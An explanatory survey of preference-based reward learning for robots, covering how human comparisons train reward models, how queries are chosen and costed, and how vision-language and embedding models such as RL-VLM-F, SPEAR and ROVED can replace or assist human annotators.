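# Using pretrained language and vision models to choose what robots ask people

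## How robots learn from human comparisons, and what a question costs

Preference-based reward learning teaches a robot what a person wants. The person sees two examples of the robot's behaviour and says which is better. A program uses many such answers to build a numerical score for behaviour, and the robot practises until it scores well. Engineers use this method when good behaviour is easy to recognise but hard to put into a formula. Examples include how far a kitchen robot should keep from a glass and how quickly it should reach for a plate. AI companies use the same technique, under the name reinforcement learning from human feedback, to adjust chatbots.

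Each answer takes a person's time, and one task can need hundreds of answers, so researchers have begun to give parts of the job to large pretrained models. Language models are pretrained on text and can write, rate and answer questions. Vision-language models relate images or video to text and can judge how well a picture matches a written task. Knowing how the method works without these models makes it easier to see where they could save time or make the results worse.

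### Why a reward is hard to write

Reinforcement learning trains a robot by trial and error. After each action, a program returns a number called the reward. Training adjusts the robot's policy, the rule that picks an action in each situation, to increase the total reward. Someone has to write the reward program. In a video game, it can simply return the score. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives cleaning a table and scrambling an egg as examples of tasks with no ready-made score. The reward has to be computed from the robot's sensor readings, and it is unclear what function of camera pixels and joint angles would identify a scrambled egg.

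A reward that looks sensible may still produce the wrong behaviour. In *PEBBLE*, Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021) trained a simulated two-legged figure on a standard benchmark's hand-written reward. It earned the maximum score while walking on one leg. After 200 comparisons from a human trainer, it walked on both legs.

Robots can also learn from demonstrations, but people find it hard to steer an arm with many joints through a task. Christiano and colleagues found that people gave consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent numerical scores. On their simulated robots, comparisons even trained the score function better than the true numerical totals did, probably because the totals vary so much in scale.

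### From answers to a reward model

A trajectory is a stretch of robot behaviour recorded as video or as a sequence of states and actions. A preference query is a question about which of two or more trajectories, or which kind of behaviour, a person prefers. The annotator is whoever answers the query, which may be a person, a program or a pretrained model. A computer uses the answers to fit a reward model, a learned function that scores behaviour and approximates what the person wants.

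The fitting needs a rule that connects scores with answers, since people do not pick the better option every time. Most researchers use the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 that turns the difference between two scores into the probability that one option is preferred. Write R(A) for the total reward of trajectory A and R(B) for that of trajectory B. Then

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{e^{R(A)}}{e^{R(A)} + e^{R(B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R(A) - R(B))}}$$

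If two trajectories have equal scores, each has a 50 per cent chance of being chosen. A one-point lead gives A a 73 per cent chance, a two-point lead 88 and a three-point lead 95. Only the difference counts, as with the Elo ratings of chess players, so adding ten points to every trajectory changes no prediction. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) multiplies both scores by a coefficient that expresses how reliably the person picks the better option. When the coefficient is zero, the person chooses at random. As it grows, even a small lead makes the choice nearly certain.

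Training adjusts the reward model's parameters to raise the probability it assigns to the answers people gave. The penalty for each answer is the negative natural logarithm of that probability. An answer to which the model assigned 88 per cent has a penalty of about 0.13, while one to which it assigned 12 per cent has a penalty of about 2.1 and changes the parameters much more.

In the system of Christiano and colleagues, three processes run at the same time. The robot acts and uses the current reward model to improve its policy. The software picks pairs of one- to two-second clips of the robot's recent behavior and sends them to a person to compare. It also refits the reward model to all the answers so far. People must keep answering questions while the robot learns, because a better policy reaches situations nobody has judged. When the researchers instead collected every answer at the start,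 the reward model captured only part of the goal. In the video game Pong, the player sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to very long rallies.

A second line of work restricts the possible rewards more tightly and needs fewer answers. The designer lists features, which are measurable properties of behaviour such as speed or distance from a person, and assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of them, with only the weights unknown. The computer starts with a prior, the probabilities it gives to possible rewards before any answers. After each answer, it multiplies each candidate's probability by how likely that answer would be if the candidate were correct. Jeon and colleagues note that if the person is perfectly reliable, one comparison cuts the space of candidate weights in half. The prior can also include information from demonstrations. The system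 in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) starts with a few of these and then uses questions to refine the estimate.

### Choosing the next question

Active query selection means choosing the next question by how much information its answer is expected to provide. *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) applied this method to continuous robot motion. Its program generates pairs of driving trajectories from scratch and searches for the pair whose comparison will rule out the largest volume of candidate reward functions. In simulated driving, the program converged on the correct reward function faster than methods that did not choose their questions. The researchers then ran a user study.

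Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) proved in *Asking Easy Questions* that the best possible query under volume removal shows the person the same trajectory twice. The method works in practice because the search usually gets stuck at some other pair before finding that one. But it still sometimes picks two trajectories that are nearly identical. For example, a robot learning a person's preferred speed, anywhere from 0 to 10 metres per second, could split the range in half by asking whether 4.9 or 5.1 is better, but nobody can tell those speeds apart.

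Their replacement is information gain, the amount by which the answer is expected to reduce uncertainty about the reward. It is measured in bits, and a fair coin toss has one bit of uncertainty. The gain equals the uncertainty about what the person will answer, minus the uncertainty about the answer that would remain if the person's reward were already known. This remaining uncertainty measures how hard the question is for the person.

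For example, suppose the robot has two candidate rewards, "fast" and "careful", each with probability one half, and three queries to choose from.

| Chance of answer A under "fast" / "careful" | Uncertainty about the answer (bits) | Uncertainty if the reward were known (bits) | Information gain (bits) | Volume-removal score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 / 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 / 0.9 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0 | 0.18 |
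| 0.5 / 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.50 |

The query in the top row might compare a quick pass close to a pedestrian with a slow detour. Answer A raises the probability of "fast" from 0.5 to 0.9, and the query provides about 0.53 bits of information. In the middle row, one trajectory might drop the plate. Both kinds of person dislike that, so the answer doesn't help the robot tell which kind it is dealing with. The bottom row is the 4.9-or-5.1 question. Its answer is as unpredictable as possible, but it provides no information because a person with either reward would be guessing. Volume removal still gives it the same score as the top row, because either answer removes half the weight of each candidate, even though their relative probabilities don't change.

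Bıyık and colleagues tested both criteria with 15 people on simulated tasks and 12 people on a Fetch robot, which has a wheeled base and one arm. Each participant answered 15 questions of each kind in random order without knowing which was which. Participants rated the information-gain questions easier in all three settings, and in the two simulated tasks they also preferred the behaviour learned from those answers. In *Training Robots with Natural and Lightweight Human Feedback*, a later overview of his own work, Bıyık describes the improvement in data-efficiency over the methods of the time as tenfold.

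Information gain is still an imperfect target because it rewards knowledge of every weight equally, including weights that hardly affect what the robot will do. In *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning*, Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues instead score a question by how closely the rewards that remain plausible after the answer would agree in their effects, such as how they rank trajectories. They report improvements of up to 85 per cent over information gain when the reward has to carry over to a new setting. However, all their answers came from a simulated person, which they tuned to agree with the true reward about 95 per cent of the time.

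When the reward model is a neural network instead of a short list of weights, the exact calculation takes too much computation, so researchers use cruder rules. Christiano and colleagues trained three reward models on different samples of the answers and asked about the pairs on which the three disagreed most. On some tasks this did worse than picking pairs at random. Lee and colleagues chose the pairs whose predicted answer was closest to 50–50, which helped with a four-legged robot but made no difference with two simpler robots. Their rule accounts for only the first column of uncertainties in the table, so it cannot distinguish an informative pair from two clips that look alike.

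### Four measures of effort

Papers in this field usually report human effort as a number of queries. Christiano and colleagues came close to the results of ordinary reinforcement learning on eight simulated robot tasks with 700 answers from people, and they used 5,500 for Atari games. Lee and colleagues designed PEBBLE to get more out of each answer. The robot first explores without any reward, so the earliest clips show varied behaviour instead of aimless twitching. Each time the reward model changes, the software rescores all the robot's stored experience so that it remains usable. On three walking and running tasks, PEBBLE with 1,400 answers matched a robot trained on the true reward. On the same tasks, the older approach with up to 2,100 answers fell short of its own equivalent trained on the true reward. PEBBLE is now a common baseline for new methods, including several that use pretrained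 models.

The study by Bıyık and colleagues used 15 questions per method, far fewer than these figures. But the designers had already done part of the teaching by choosing the features, so the comparison is unfair.

The number of queries is only a rough guide to human time, because some queries take much longer to answer than others. The contractors who worked for Christiano and colleagues took three to five seconds per query on average, and whole experiments needed between half an hour and five hours of human time. Longer clips were more informative per question but less so per frame, so the researchers used the shortest clips for which people didn't spend most of their time working out what they were seeing. In *Vibrotactile Preference Learning* (2026), a study of vibration patterns rather than robots, 40 comparisons took an average of 12 minutes and 43 seconds including replays, or about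 19 seconds each.

Researchers usually measure the mental load of answering questions with the NASA-TLX, a questionnaire on which people rate a task's mental demand, physical demand and effort, among other things. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) compared people who answered preference queries with people who corrected a robot by moving its arm. Physical demand averaged 3.8 for the queries and 31.7 for moving the arm. The study found no evidence that the queries demanded more thought, but with separate groups of 12 it could easily have missed a moderate difference. In *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning* (2026), on assistive robots for people with paralysis, participants found free-form spoken or written feedback less demanding than comparisons on every scale. But the comparison method asked about every possible pair, 153 in all, so the result is weak evidence against methods that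 ask only selected questions. Some participants in the vibration study found the session far more tiring than others did, with effort averaging 7.7 on a scale of 0 to 20 and a standard deviation of 6.5.

People cannot answer every question. Christiano and colleagues let their contractors mark two clips as equally good or as impossible to compare. A tie still trains the reward model by pulling the two scores together. An "impossible" answer is discarded, though it takes the same few seconds as any other. Bıyık and colleagues asked participants after each question whether they could tell the options apart, and volume removal produced several pairs that they could not. A paper that counts only usable answers omits the time people spent on the unusable ones.

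These measures can conflict, since a more informative question may take longer to think about. Bıyık and colleagues give each question a cost and subtract it from the information gain. They prove that the robot should stop asking exactly when the best remaining question's cost exceeds its information gain. The cost could be seconds, tedium or anything else, but somebody has to decide how many seconds a bit of information is worth. In their simulations, the researchers set the key constant by testing it on 100 simulated users.

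### What scripted annotators leave out

Most published comparisons between methods use simulated tests in which scripted annotators replace people. A scripted annotator is a program that answers from a known reward function. It costs nothing to use, doesn't get tired and lets researchers check the learned behaviour against the true reward. *RIME* (2024) defines the usual kinds. The oracle always picks the trajectory with the higher true reward. The "equal" annotator declares a tie when the two rewards are close. The "mistake" annotator gives the oracle's answer but flips it with a fixed probability.

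Such a test can measure human effort only by counting queries. The program replies immediately and has no mental load, so the test can't measure how long a person would take to answer or how demanding they would find the questions. A programmer can add a rule for skipping questions, but the share skipped then follows from the rule and doesn't measure what people find difficult. A method that halves the number of questions by making each one twice as hard to judge would therefore look like a clear success.

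The number of comparisons a robot needs from scripted annotators may differ from the number it needs from people. On the robot tasks of Christiano and colleagues, human answers ranged from half as useful as scripted ones to equally useful, except on a simulated four-legged "ant". People did better than the script there, apparently because their instructions told them to favour clips in which the robot stood upright. The range is rough because it comes from single runs with people. *Preference Transformer* (2023) reports that older methods did better with scripted annotators than with real ones on some easy tasks, and warns that scripted tests can mislead. In *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark that uses imperfect scripted annotators, existing methods often did poorly when some labels were wrong.

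Simulated errors may also differ in kind from human ones. A simulated annotator that flips answers at a fixed rate is as likely to err on an obvious pair as on a close one, whereas under the Bradley–Terry model people err mostly on close pairs. Lee and colleagues did run tests with people, using 50 to 200 queries to teach a backflip, a leg wave and other tricks, but those people were the researchers themselves, who knew better than most what feedback the algorithm needed.

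### Where a pretrained model can enter

The most direct way to use a pretrained model is to have it answer questions in the person's place. Sadigh's lecture slides, *Interactive Learning in the Era of Large Models*, describe a language model that read summaries of a negotiation game and judged whether a player had shown the style the user wanted. Players trained on its verdicts did only 4 per cent worse on average than players trained on the true reward. RL-VLM-F does something similar for robots, using a vision-language model to compare images. The Bradley–Terry formula treats all annotators alike, so where the pretrained model's judgement differs from the person's, the reward model will learn the pretrained model's judgement. ROVED is a compromise that sends only the doubtful comparisons to a person.

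In other systems, people still answer the questions, but a language model helps determine what they are shown. In Language-Guided Preference Learning, the model proposes the options, so even the first questions can be about behaviour close to what the person described. MAPLE uses a language model to filter out questions that a person would find hard to answer, but a test can show this benefit only if its annotator finds some questions difficult. A language model can also name the features, which a designer would otherwise do. If it omits a feature the person cares about, however, asking more questions about the others will not recover it. A language model can also write questions about general behaviour, such as whether the robot should slow down near people, so that the person does not have to watch videos.

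A robot must also decide when to ask. KnowNo, a robot planner, asks a person for help when its language model's confidence scores leave more than one plausible action. Like the stopping rule of Bıyık and colleagues, this method depends on accurate probabilities. If the language model assigns high confidence to a wrong action, KnowNo may not ask for help.

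## RL-VLM-F: a vision-language model answers in the person's place

In *RL-VLM-F* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2024), a person describes a task in one sentence, and a vision-language model then answers every preference query. For a simulated arm that had to push a cube into a hole, the sentence was "minimize the distance between the cube and the hole". The method builds on PEBBLE but replaces the human trainer with the vision-language model.

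Researchers had already tried taking rewards directly from pretrained models. CLIP, for example, measures how closely an image matches a sentence, and they used that similarity as the reward. These scores are noisy and depend heavily on the sentence's wording. Wang and colleagues expected a model to be more reliable at choosing the better of two images than at scoring a single image, much as Christiano and colleagues had found with people.

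### From a sentence to a reward model

While the robot practises in a simulator, the program saves camera images. At regular intervals it picks pairs of these images at random and sends each pair to the vision-language model with the task sentence. Each option is one still image, so it shows where the objects are but not how the robot moved them there.

The program queries the model twice about each pair. It first prompts the model to describe both images and compare how well they achieve the goal. It then includes that description in a second prompt for a label: 0 if the first image is better, 1 if the second is better, and −1 if there is no discernible difference. Only the task sentence in the prompts changes from one task to the next. When the researchers requested a label without the description, robots did worse on three of the four tasks tested.

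The program discards every pair labelled −1, including ties, which Christiano and colleagues would have kept for training. Each discarded pair takes two calls to the model but adds no training data.

The remaining labels train the reward model through the Bradley–Terry formula, applied to single images instead of whole trajectories. The rest of the training follows PEBBLE. Only the reward model takes images as input. The policy receives exact object positions from the simulator, which a real robot would have to estimate.

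### Results on seven simulated tasks

Wang and colleagues tested the method on seven tasks. One was balancing a pole on a cart, and three used a robot arm to open a drawer, push a football into a goal and sweep a cube into a hole. The other three involved materials that are hard to describe in code: folding a cloth, straightening a rope and moving a glass of water without spilling. They used Google's Gemini-Pro to answer the queries for every task except cloth folding, where it did poorly and they used OpenAI's GPT-4V instead.

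Averaged over five runs, RL-VLM-F did better on every task than the other methods that used only a sentence and images. It also matched or beat a scripted annotator using the benchmark's own reward on every task except the cloth task. Rewards based on CLIP and on a similar model, BLIP-2, solved only the pole-balancing task.

One of the rival methods had the same vision-language model score each image from 0 to 1. On the drawer task, the model probably gave most images a zero, and the reward model learned to predict zero everywhere, which left the robot with no signal to learn from. Comparing two images avoids this problem because, even if both attempts failed, the drawer may be slightly further open in one of them.

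On the cube task, RL-VLM-F beat the scripted annotator. Wang and colleagues suspect this is because the benchmark's reward gives the robot credit for grasping the cube, which is unnecessary for pushing it into a hole. But the learned reward also had flaws. It rose and fell many times during an expert's successful attempt, and on the cube task it did not peak where progress was greatest.

No people answered queries or judged the finished behaviour in these tests, but people still did some work that a count of queries does not include. The researchers made the simulated arm transparent in three tasks to focus the model on the object. Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs (2026) did the same in *Beyond Pairwise Feedback*. They also had to try several tasks and camera settings before they found ones their models could judge, and grasping was especially difficult.

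Other researchers have since changed how robots are trained on the machine annotator's answers, though their methods still depend on those answers being right. *Real-World Offline Reinforcement Learning from Vision Language Model Feedback* (2024) applies this kind of feedback to offline learning, in which a robot learns from recorded data instead of new practice. *Policy Learning from Large Vision-Language Model Feedback without Reward Modeling* (2025) leaves out the reward model and trains the policy directly on the vision-language model's answers.

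### How often the answers are right

Wang and colleagues sorted image pairs into ten groups by how much the two images differed in true task progress. As the difference grew, the vision-language model made fewer mistakes and more often chose one image over the other. It gave more right answers than wrong ones on every task, but the proportion of right answers varied too much between tasks and groups to summarize with one number.

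A final image does not show the route the robot took. In *VARP*, Singh, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) drew the path of the robot's hand onto the last image of each attempt, as a line that darkens over time. They asked GPT-4o to compare attempts at the drawer, football and cube tasks, and checked its answers against the benchmark's reward. When two attempts ended in nearly identical states, GPT-4o was right in 68 per cent of comparisons using the final images alone and 84 per cent with the paths drawn in. The researchers discarded pairs for which GPT-4o gave no preference and do not report how many pairs they tested, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

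Singh and colleagues also report that success rates rose from below 50 per cent to around 80. But they had made a second change, adding a training term that raises the reward model's scores for whatever the robot currently does, so the improvement cannot be attributed to the sketches alone.

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *PRIMT*, compared GPT-4o's answers with human experts' labels for 200 pairs of attempts at pressing a button. They sorted the pairs into 20 groups by how different the attempts looked. GPT-4o was generally more accurate when the attempts looked more different. Each group had only ten pairs on average, so the overall trend is more reliable than the result for any one group.

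PRIMT's examples from a door-opening task suggest that still images can miss how a robot moves. From a series of frames, GPT-4o correctly identified that the gripper in one attempt had touched the hinge side of the door instead of the handle. In another pair, both attempts opened the door, but one robot hesitated and drifted backwards. GPT-4o missed this when given frames, but it preferred the smoother attempt when given the recorded positions as text. With positions alone, however, it once judged a failed attempt equal to a successful one. PRIMT therefore collects answers based on images and answers based on text. When they conflict, it gives more weight to the images if the attempts look different and to the text if the motion differs.

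### A bias towards the second image

An annotator who judges two images only by their content will pick the same one whichever comes first. In *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, Müller and Kudenko (2026) tested whether two small vision-language models do this. For each of seven simulated tasks, they took 100 images from expert attempts and asked a model about every combination in both orders, which gave 10,000 answers per task. Ovis2, with 16 billion parameters, judged four tasks in the Meta-World simulator, and Qwen3-VL, with 8 billion, judged three in a simulated kitchen.

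| Task | Model | Chose the second image | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press button | Ovis2 | 81% | 59.4% |
| Open window | Ovis2 | 94% | 54.7% |
| Open drawer | Ovis2 | 93% | 47.7% |
| Open door | Ovis2 | 89% | 48.5% |
| Open microwave | Qwen3-VL | 40% | 75.3% |
| Turn on burner | Qwen3-VL | 41% | 70.2% |
| Flip light switch | Qwen3-VL | 56% | 60.4% |

A program that always chose the second image would score 49.5 per cent. Ovis2 scored barely higher than that on the window task and slightly lower on the drawer and door tasks. Qwen3-VL had only a mild bias, towards the first image on two tasks and the second image on the other.

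The test therefore shows the strong bias only for Ovis2 on Meta-World images. It used each model in only one simulator, with a different prompt, so it cannot separate the effect of the model from that of the images. But Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SPEAR*, had the same problem when they started with RL-VLM-F's prompt. Their model too often favoured whichever candidate came later.

The counts in Müller and Kudenko's test also show how much of the accuracy is real judgement. On the button task, Ovis2 must have changed its choice of image on at least 61 per cent of pairs when the order changed. Each of those pairs produces one right answer and one wrong one, so all the accuracy above chance comes from the pairs on which Ovis2 was consistent, and it must have been right on at least three-quarters of them. By the same arithmetic, its consistent answers on the drawer and door tasks were wrong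 more often than right.

These two kinds of error affect the reward model differently. RL-VLM-F randomizes the order of the images in each pair, so a vision-language model that always picks the second image favours each image equally often. Over many queries, its answers bring the images' scores closer together, which weakens the reward but does not make it favour the worse image. But if the vision-language model consistently mistakes a less open drawer for a more open one, the reward model learns that mistake, and collecting more such answers reinforces it.

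### Attempts to get better answers

The simplest correction for order bias is to ask the model about each pair in both orders and keep the answer only if it is the same both times. On the button task, this would have doubled the number of queries and discarded most pairs, but the remaining labels would have been much more accurate. On the drawer and door tasks, most of the remaining labels would have been wrong. PRIMT uses a less strict version that repeats each query with the attempts in shuffled order and takes a majority vote.

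Letting the model abstain helps only if it does so when it is unsure. Ovis2 almost never abstained, expressing no preference on only 98 of its 10,000 drawer comparisons and 26 of its door comparisons, even though its accuracy on both was no better than chance.

Wu, Liu and colleagues addressed this in SPEAR by having the model analyse each clip separately before comparing them, and by telling it to be cautious. This improved the labels but left many queries unanswered. SPEAR therefore trains a small program to predict, from how the two clips look, whether the model will answer. It multiplies that probability by the expected information gain and picks the pairs with the highest scores. A pair with an expected gain of 0.5 bits and a 40 per cent chance of an answer scores 0.20, so it ranks below a pair with 0.3 bits and a 90 per cent chance, which scores 0.27. Bıyık and colleagues chose questions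 that people could answer easily, and SPEAR applies much the same idea to the model.

Wu, Liu and colleagues report that SPEAR had an average success rate of about 88 per cent on six Meta-World tasks, against 65 per cent for RL-VLM-F. Most of the difference comes from two tasks. SPEAR opened a drawer in 87 per cent of attempts and RL-VLM-F in 11 per cent, while SPEAR pressed a button in 58 per cent and RL-VLM-F in 13 per cent. SPEAR also starts the robot off with a simple reward program, which the vision-language model generates from measurable distances, so better queries do not explain all of its lead. The researchers also trained a two-armed robot, Mobile ALOHA, on three tasks without simulation.

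Another way to get more from each call is to show the model several images and ask for a ranking. Katkuri and colleagues did this with GPT-5.6 Luna, using three, four or five images at a time. They trained the reward model with the Plackett–Luce formula, which treats a ranking as a series of choices. The annotator picks the best of all the images, then the best of those left, and so on. For three images,

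$$P(A \text{ over } B \text{ over } C) = \frac{e^{R(A)}}{e^{R(A)} + e^{R(B)} + e^{R(C)}} \times \frac{e^{R(B)}}{e^{R(B)} + e^{R(C)}}$$

With two images, it reduces to the Bradley–Terry formula. Ranking four images takes one call and gives six pairwise comparisons, while RL-VLM-F needs two calls for a single comparison.

| Success rate over five runs | Open drawer | Close door | Press button |
|---|---|---|---|
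| RL-VLM-F (1,456 calls per run) | 92% | 39% | 28% |
| Pairs, one call each (728 calls) | 89% | 39% | 38% |
| Rankings of four (728 calls) | 86% | 48% | 41% |
| Oracle baseline | 86% | 100% | 88% |

Rankings did about as well as pairs with the same number of calls or fewer. On the door and button tasks, the three methods that used the vision-language model had standard errors of 12 to 21 points, so the apparent lead there could easily be chance. Splitting each ranking into pairs and training in the usual way worked about as well as Plackett–Luce. When the budget was cut to 182 calls, with rankings of three, average success on the drawer task fell to 49 per cent, and individual runs ranged from 0 to 85 per cent.

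The drawer results also show that a success rate means little outside its own experiment. RL-VLM-F opened the drawer 11 per cent of the time in SPEAR's tests and 92 per cent of the time here, where the researchers had adjusted the camera and used GPT-5.6 Luna. The choice of model can greatly affect performance. In preliminary trials by Katkuri and colleagues, Qwen3-VL with 8 billion parameters produced no successful policies. Wang, Zhao and colleagues cut PRIMT's costs by 94 per cent by using a smaller version of GPT-4o, but performance fell by 16 to 26 per cent.

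Müller and Kudenko accept that a small model will make mistakes and try to limit the damage. Their robot receives a true reward whenever the object is in its goal position. The learned score, which they call the potential and write as Φ, only adds a bonus for moving from a state s to a better state s′:

$$F = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Here γ is the usual discount on later rewards. Over a whole attempt, the bonuses cancel out except for a term fixed by the starting state, so the policies that were best under the true reward remain the best even when the scores are wrong. Across the tasks, robots given the bonuses learned faster than robots given the true reward alone, though only slightly on the drawer and door. Adding an RL-VLM-F reward directly to the true reward interfered with learning on three of the five tasks in the main comparison. In a separate test on the door task with simulated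 answers, labels began to speed up learning once about 60 per cent of them were correct. The method needs someone to provide a reliable test of success.

All these systems prompt a general-purpose model and then fit a new reward model for each task. Robometer (March 2026) is instead a general reward model trained on comparisons between trajectories. Training a model specifically to judge robots could make it better at recognising progress, but it will still apply the standard used to make its training comparisons.

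### Task success and personal taste

Most of these accuracy figures measure agreement with a benchmark's reward. They show how well a model can recognise that a drawer is further open, which is a different skill from predicting what a particular person would choose. Even judging progress can depend on what someone values. Müller and Kudenko compare a robot that has moved an object closer to its goal but lost hold of it with one that has made less progress but still has a firm grip. Which state is better depends on whether distance or control matters more.

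A task sentence usually doesn't specify how the person wants the task done. In RL-VLM-F the label depends only on the two images and the sentence, so two people who write "open the drawer" will get the same kind of reward model, even if one wants it done quickly and the other quietly. The vision-language model will still pick an image, using whatever standard it acquired in pretraining. Singh and colleagues treat a more direct path as a better one, which is reasonable for their benchmark, but someone whose robot is carrying soup might prefer a longer path that avoids a pet.

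The person could write the preference into the sentence. Wu, Zhang and Brandão (2026), in *Evaluating VLMs' Spatial Reasoning Over Robot Motion*, tested whether models can follow such instructions. They drew several possible paths through a simulated home in different colours and asked a model which one best matched a description, such as staying away from a window or moving in a zigzag. The 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL chose correctly in 71.4 per cent of 126 navigation problems. It scored 74.4 per cent on descriptions of distance from objects and 63.9 per cent on descriptions of the path's style, though only 36 problems tested style. It scored 65.5 per cent on 432 problems in which an arm moved among objects on a table.

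These scores can't be compared directly with accuracy on pairs, because the model chose from a set of paths and guessing would not necessarily succeed half the time. The test was easier than real use in one respect, because the researchers wrote each description to fit only one of the displayed paths. A person giving an instruction has not seen the alternatives and may leave out the detail that distinguishes them. Models also failed at things a conventional planner does easily, such as finding the shortest path, and sometimes chose a colour that was not in the picture.

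Some improvements that help a robot succeed at a task do little to teach it how the person wants the task done. SPEAR favours pairs that the model can tell apart, so it will tend to avoid pairs of attempts that look alike but differ in a way the person cares about, such as how hard the gripper squeezes. Potential-based shaping leaves the best policies unchanged, whatever the labels are. If the true reward depends only on whether the drawer is open, labels that favour a gentle pull may change how fast the robot learns, but they will not make gentleness part of its goal.

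## ROVED: only doubtful comparisons go to a person

*Preference VLM* (Ghosh, Raychaudhuri and colleagues, 2025) introduced PrefVLM, a system that combines labels from a pretrained vision-language model with labels from a person. Relying on the model alone would pass all its mistakes on to the reward model, and relying on a person alone could take thousands of answers. In PrefVLM, the model labels every pair of trajectories, a filter picks out labels that may be wrong, and the person relabels some of those pairs. On five simulated tasks, PrefVLM with 1,000 human answers matched PEBBLE with 2,000.

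Ghosh, Raychaudhuri and colleagues (2026) then developed PrefVLM into ROVED in *Reducing Oracle Feedback with Vision-Language Embeddings for Preference-Based RL*. The design is almost the same, but the annotator can answer a larger share of each batch, and the tests cover more tasks.

### Labels from similarity scores

ROVED uses a pretrained embedding model like CLIP, which outputs lists of numbers instead of text. One network turns the task sentence into a list, and another turns a camera image into a list of the same length. The similarity score is the cosine of the angle between the two lists. ROVED normally uses LIV, an embedding model designed for robot control.

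Each trajectory has 50 steps, with an image for each step. The program adds up the 50 similarity scores and labels the trajectory with the higher total as better. The label records only which total was higher, so totals of 12.1 and 12.0 produce the same label as totals of 15 and 9.

These labels are poor but quick to produce. Robots that learned directly from similarity scores from LIV or a comparable model, DecisionNCE, failed at the tasks. But the embedding model takes less than 0.009 seconds per label, while Gemini-Pro takes about 5 seconds per query. Ghosh and colleagues describe the difference as over three orders of magnitude, though their figures give a factor of about 550.

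### Two thresholds

The filter comes from *RIME*. It compares each machine label with the current reward model's prediction for the same pair, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. For a label that names one winner, the divergence is simply

$$D = -\ln p$$

where p is the probability that the reward model gives to the machine's choice. This is the same penalty that the reward model incurs in ordinary training. *RIME* relies on an observation about neural networks, which tend to learn general patterns before they memorise individual wrong labels. A label that still has a large penalty is therefore more likely to be wrong.

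The upper threshold is fixed at 3 ln 10, or about 6.9. A label exceeds it when p is below one in 1,000, and the program then treats the machine's choice of trajectory as wrong and flips the label. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, this requires a lead of 6.9 points. The reward model scores each step between −1 and 1, so over 50 steps an average lead of only 0.14 per step is enough.

The lower threshold changes during training:

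$$\tau_{\text{lower}} = -\ln \rho + 0.5\rho + \beta s$$

Here ρ is the largest penalty among the labels that the program accepted at the last update, and s is the standard deviation of the divergences. The multiplier β falls from 3 to 1, so the filter accepts more labels early on, when much of the robot's behaviour is still new to the reward model. Suppose ρ is 1 and s is 0.3. Early in training the threshold is 0 + 0.5 + 0.9 = 1.4, so the program accepts any label to which the reward model gives at least a 25 per cent chance. Once β has fallen to 1, the threshold is 0.8, and a label needs at least a 45 per cent chance.

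With the later threshold, five labels would fare as follows:

| Reward model's probability for the machine's choice | Divergence | What happens to the label |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.11 | Accepted |
| 50% | 0.69 | Accepted |
| 20% | 1.61 | Disputed; the annotator may see the pair |
| 1% | 4.61 | Disputed; the annotator may see the pair |
| 0.05% | 7.60 | Flipped |

A pair counts as "doubtful" here, and qualifies for the annotator, when the reward model's prediction conflicts with the machine's label, however sure or unsure either model is. In the second row, the reward model is completely undecided and the similarity totals may have been almost equal, yet the program accepts the label without review.

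### The annotator's share

The robot begins with 1,000 random steps and 5,000 steps of exploration without a reward. The annotator then answers 250 queries, which provide initial training data for both the reward model and the embedding model. From then on, the program draws 128 pairs every 3,000 steps and the embedding model labels them. The program applies the filter to all labels, old and new, so it can accept a label in one round and dispute it in the next. It sends the annotator at most 32 disputed pairs, a quarter of the number drawn. In PrefVLM the limit was 5 per cent, about six pairs.

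The reward model learns from the accepted labels, the flipped labels and the annotator's answers. If the annotator does not answer a disputed pair, ROVED leaves it out for that round. A full run in ROVED's tests used 30,000 labels, so a task with a budget of 1,000 answers got about 97 per cent of its labels from the machine, and one with a budget of 5,000 got 83 per cent.

The annotator's answers also improve the embedding model. The researchers leave LIV unchanged and add a small trainable network after each of its two encoders. They train these networks, again using the Bradley–Terry formula, so that the trajectory the annotator preferred gets the higher total similarity. The system also trains without the annotator by predicting the action the robot took between two consecutive images, which forces it to represent the small changes that the robot's movements cause.

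When Ghosh and colleagues removed the fine-tuning, success rates rose at first and later fell. The same happened when they kept the annotator's answers but dropped the action-prediction exercise. They attribute the second result to outdated answers, since the annotator had judged clips of an unskilled robot, and its behaviour looked less and less like those clips as it improved.

### Savings on eight simulated tasks

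The tests used eight Meta-World tasks: opening and closing a door, a drawer and a window, pressing a button, and sweeping an object into a hole. All results are averages over five runs with different random seeds. On most tasks ROVED matched PEBBLE with half as many answers from the annotator. The paper reports reductions of 63.5 per cent for pressing the button, 66.6 per cent for sweeping and 80 per cent for opening the drawer.

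The project page for *Reducing Oracle Feedback with Vision-Language Embeddings for Preference-Based RL* lists the number of answers for four tasks. The last column shows the difference in human time, assuming the three to five seconds per answer that contractors took in Christiano and colleagues' experiments.

| Task | ROVED | PEBBLE | Saving | Time saved per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open drawer | 5,000 | 25,000 | 80% | 17–28 hours |
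| Press button | 1,500 | 4,000 | 62.5% | 2–3.5 hours |
| Close door | 1,000 | 2,000 | 50% | 50–83 minutes |
| Close window | 1,000 | 2,000 | 50% | 50–83 minutes |

Even after an 80 per cent saving, the drawer task would take a person four to seven hours. The percentages are approximate because the researchers compared a few fixed budgets and did not search for the exact number of answers at which the two methods performed equally well. They chose the budgets after running PEBBLE with between 1,000 and 30,000 answers to find where it succeeded more than half the time. Someone with a new task would not know the right budget in advance.

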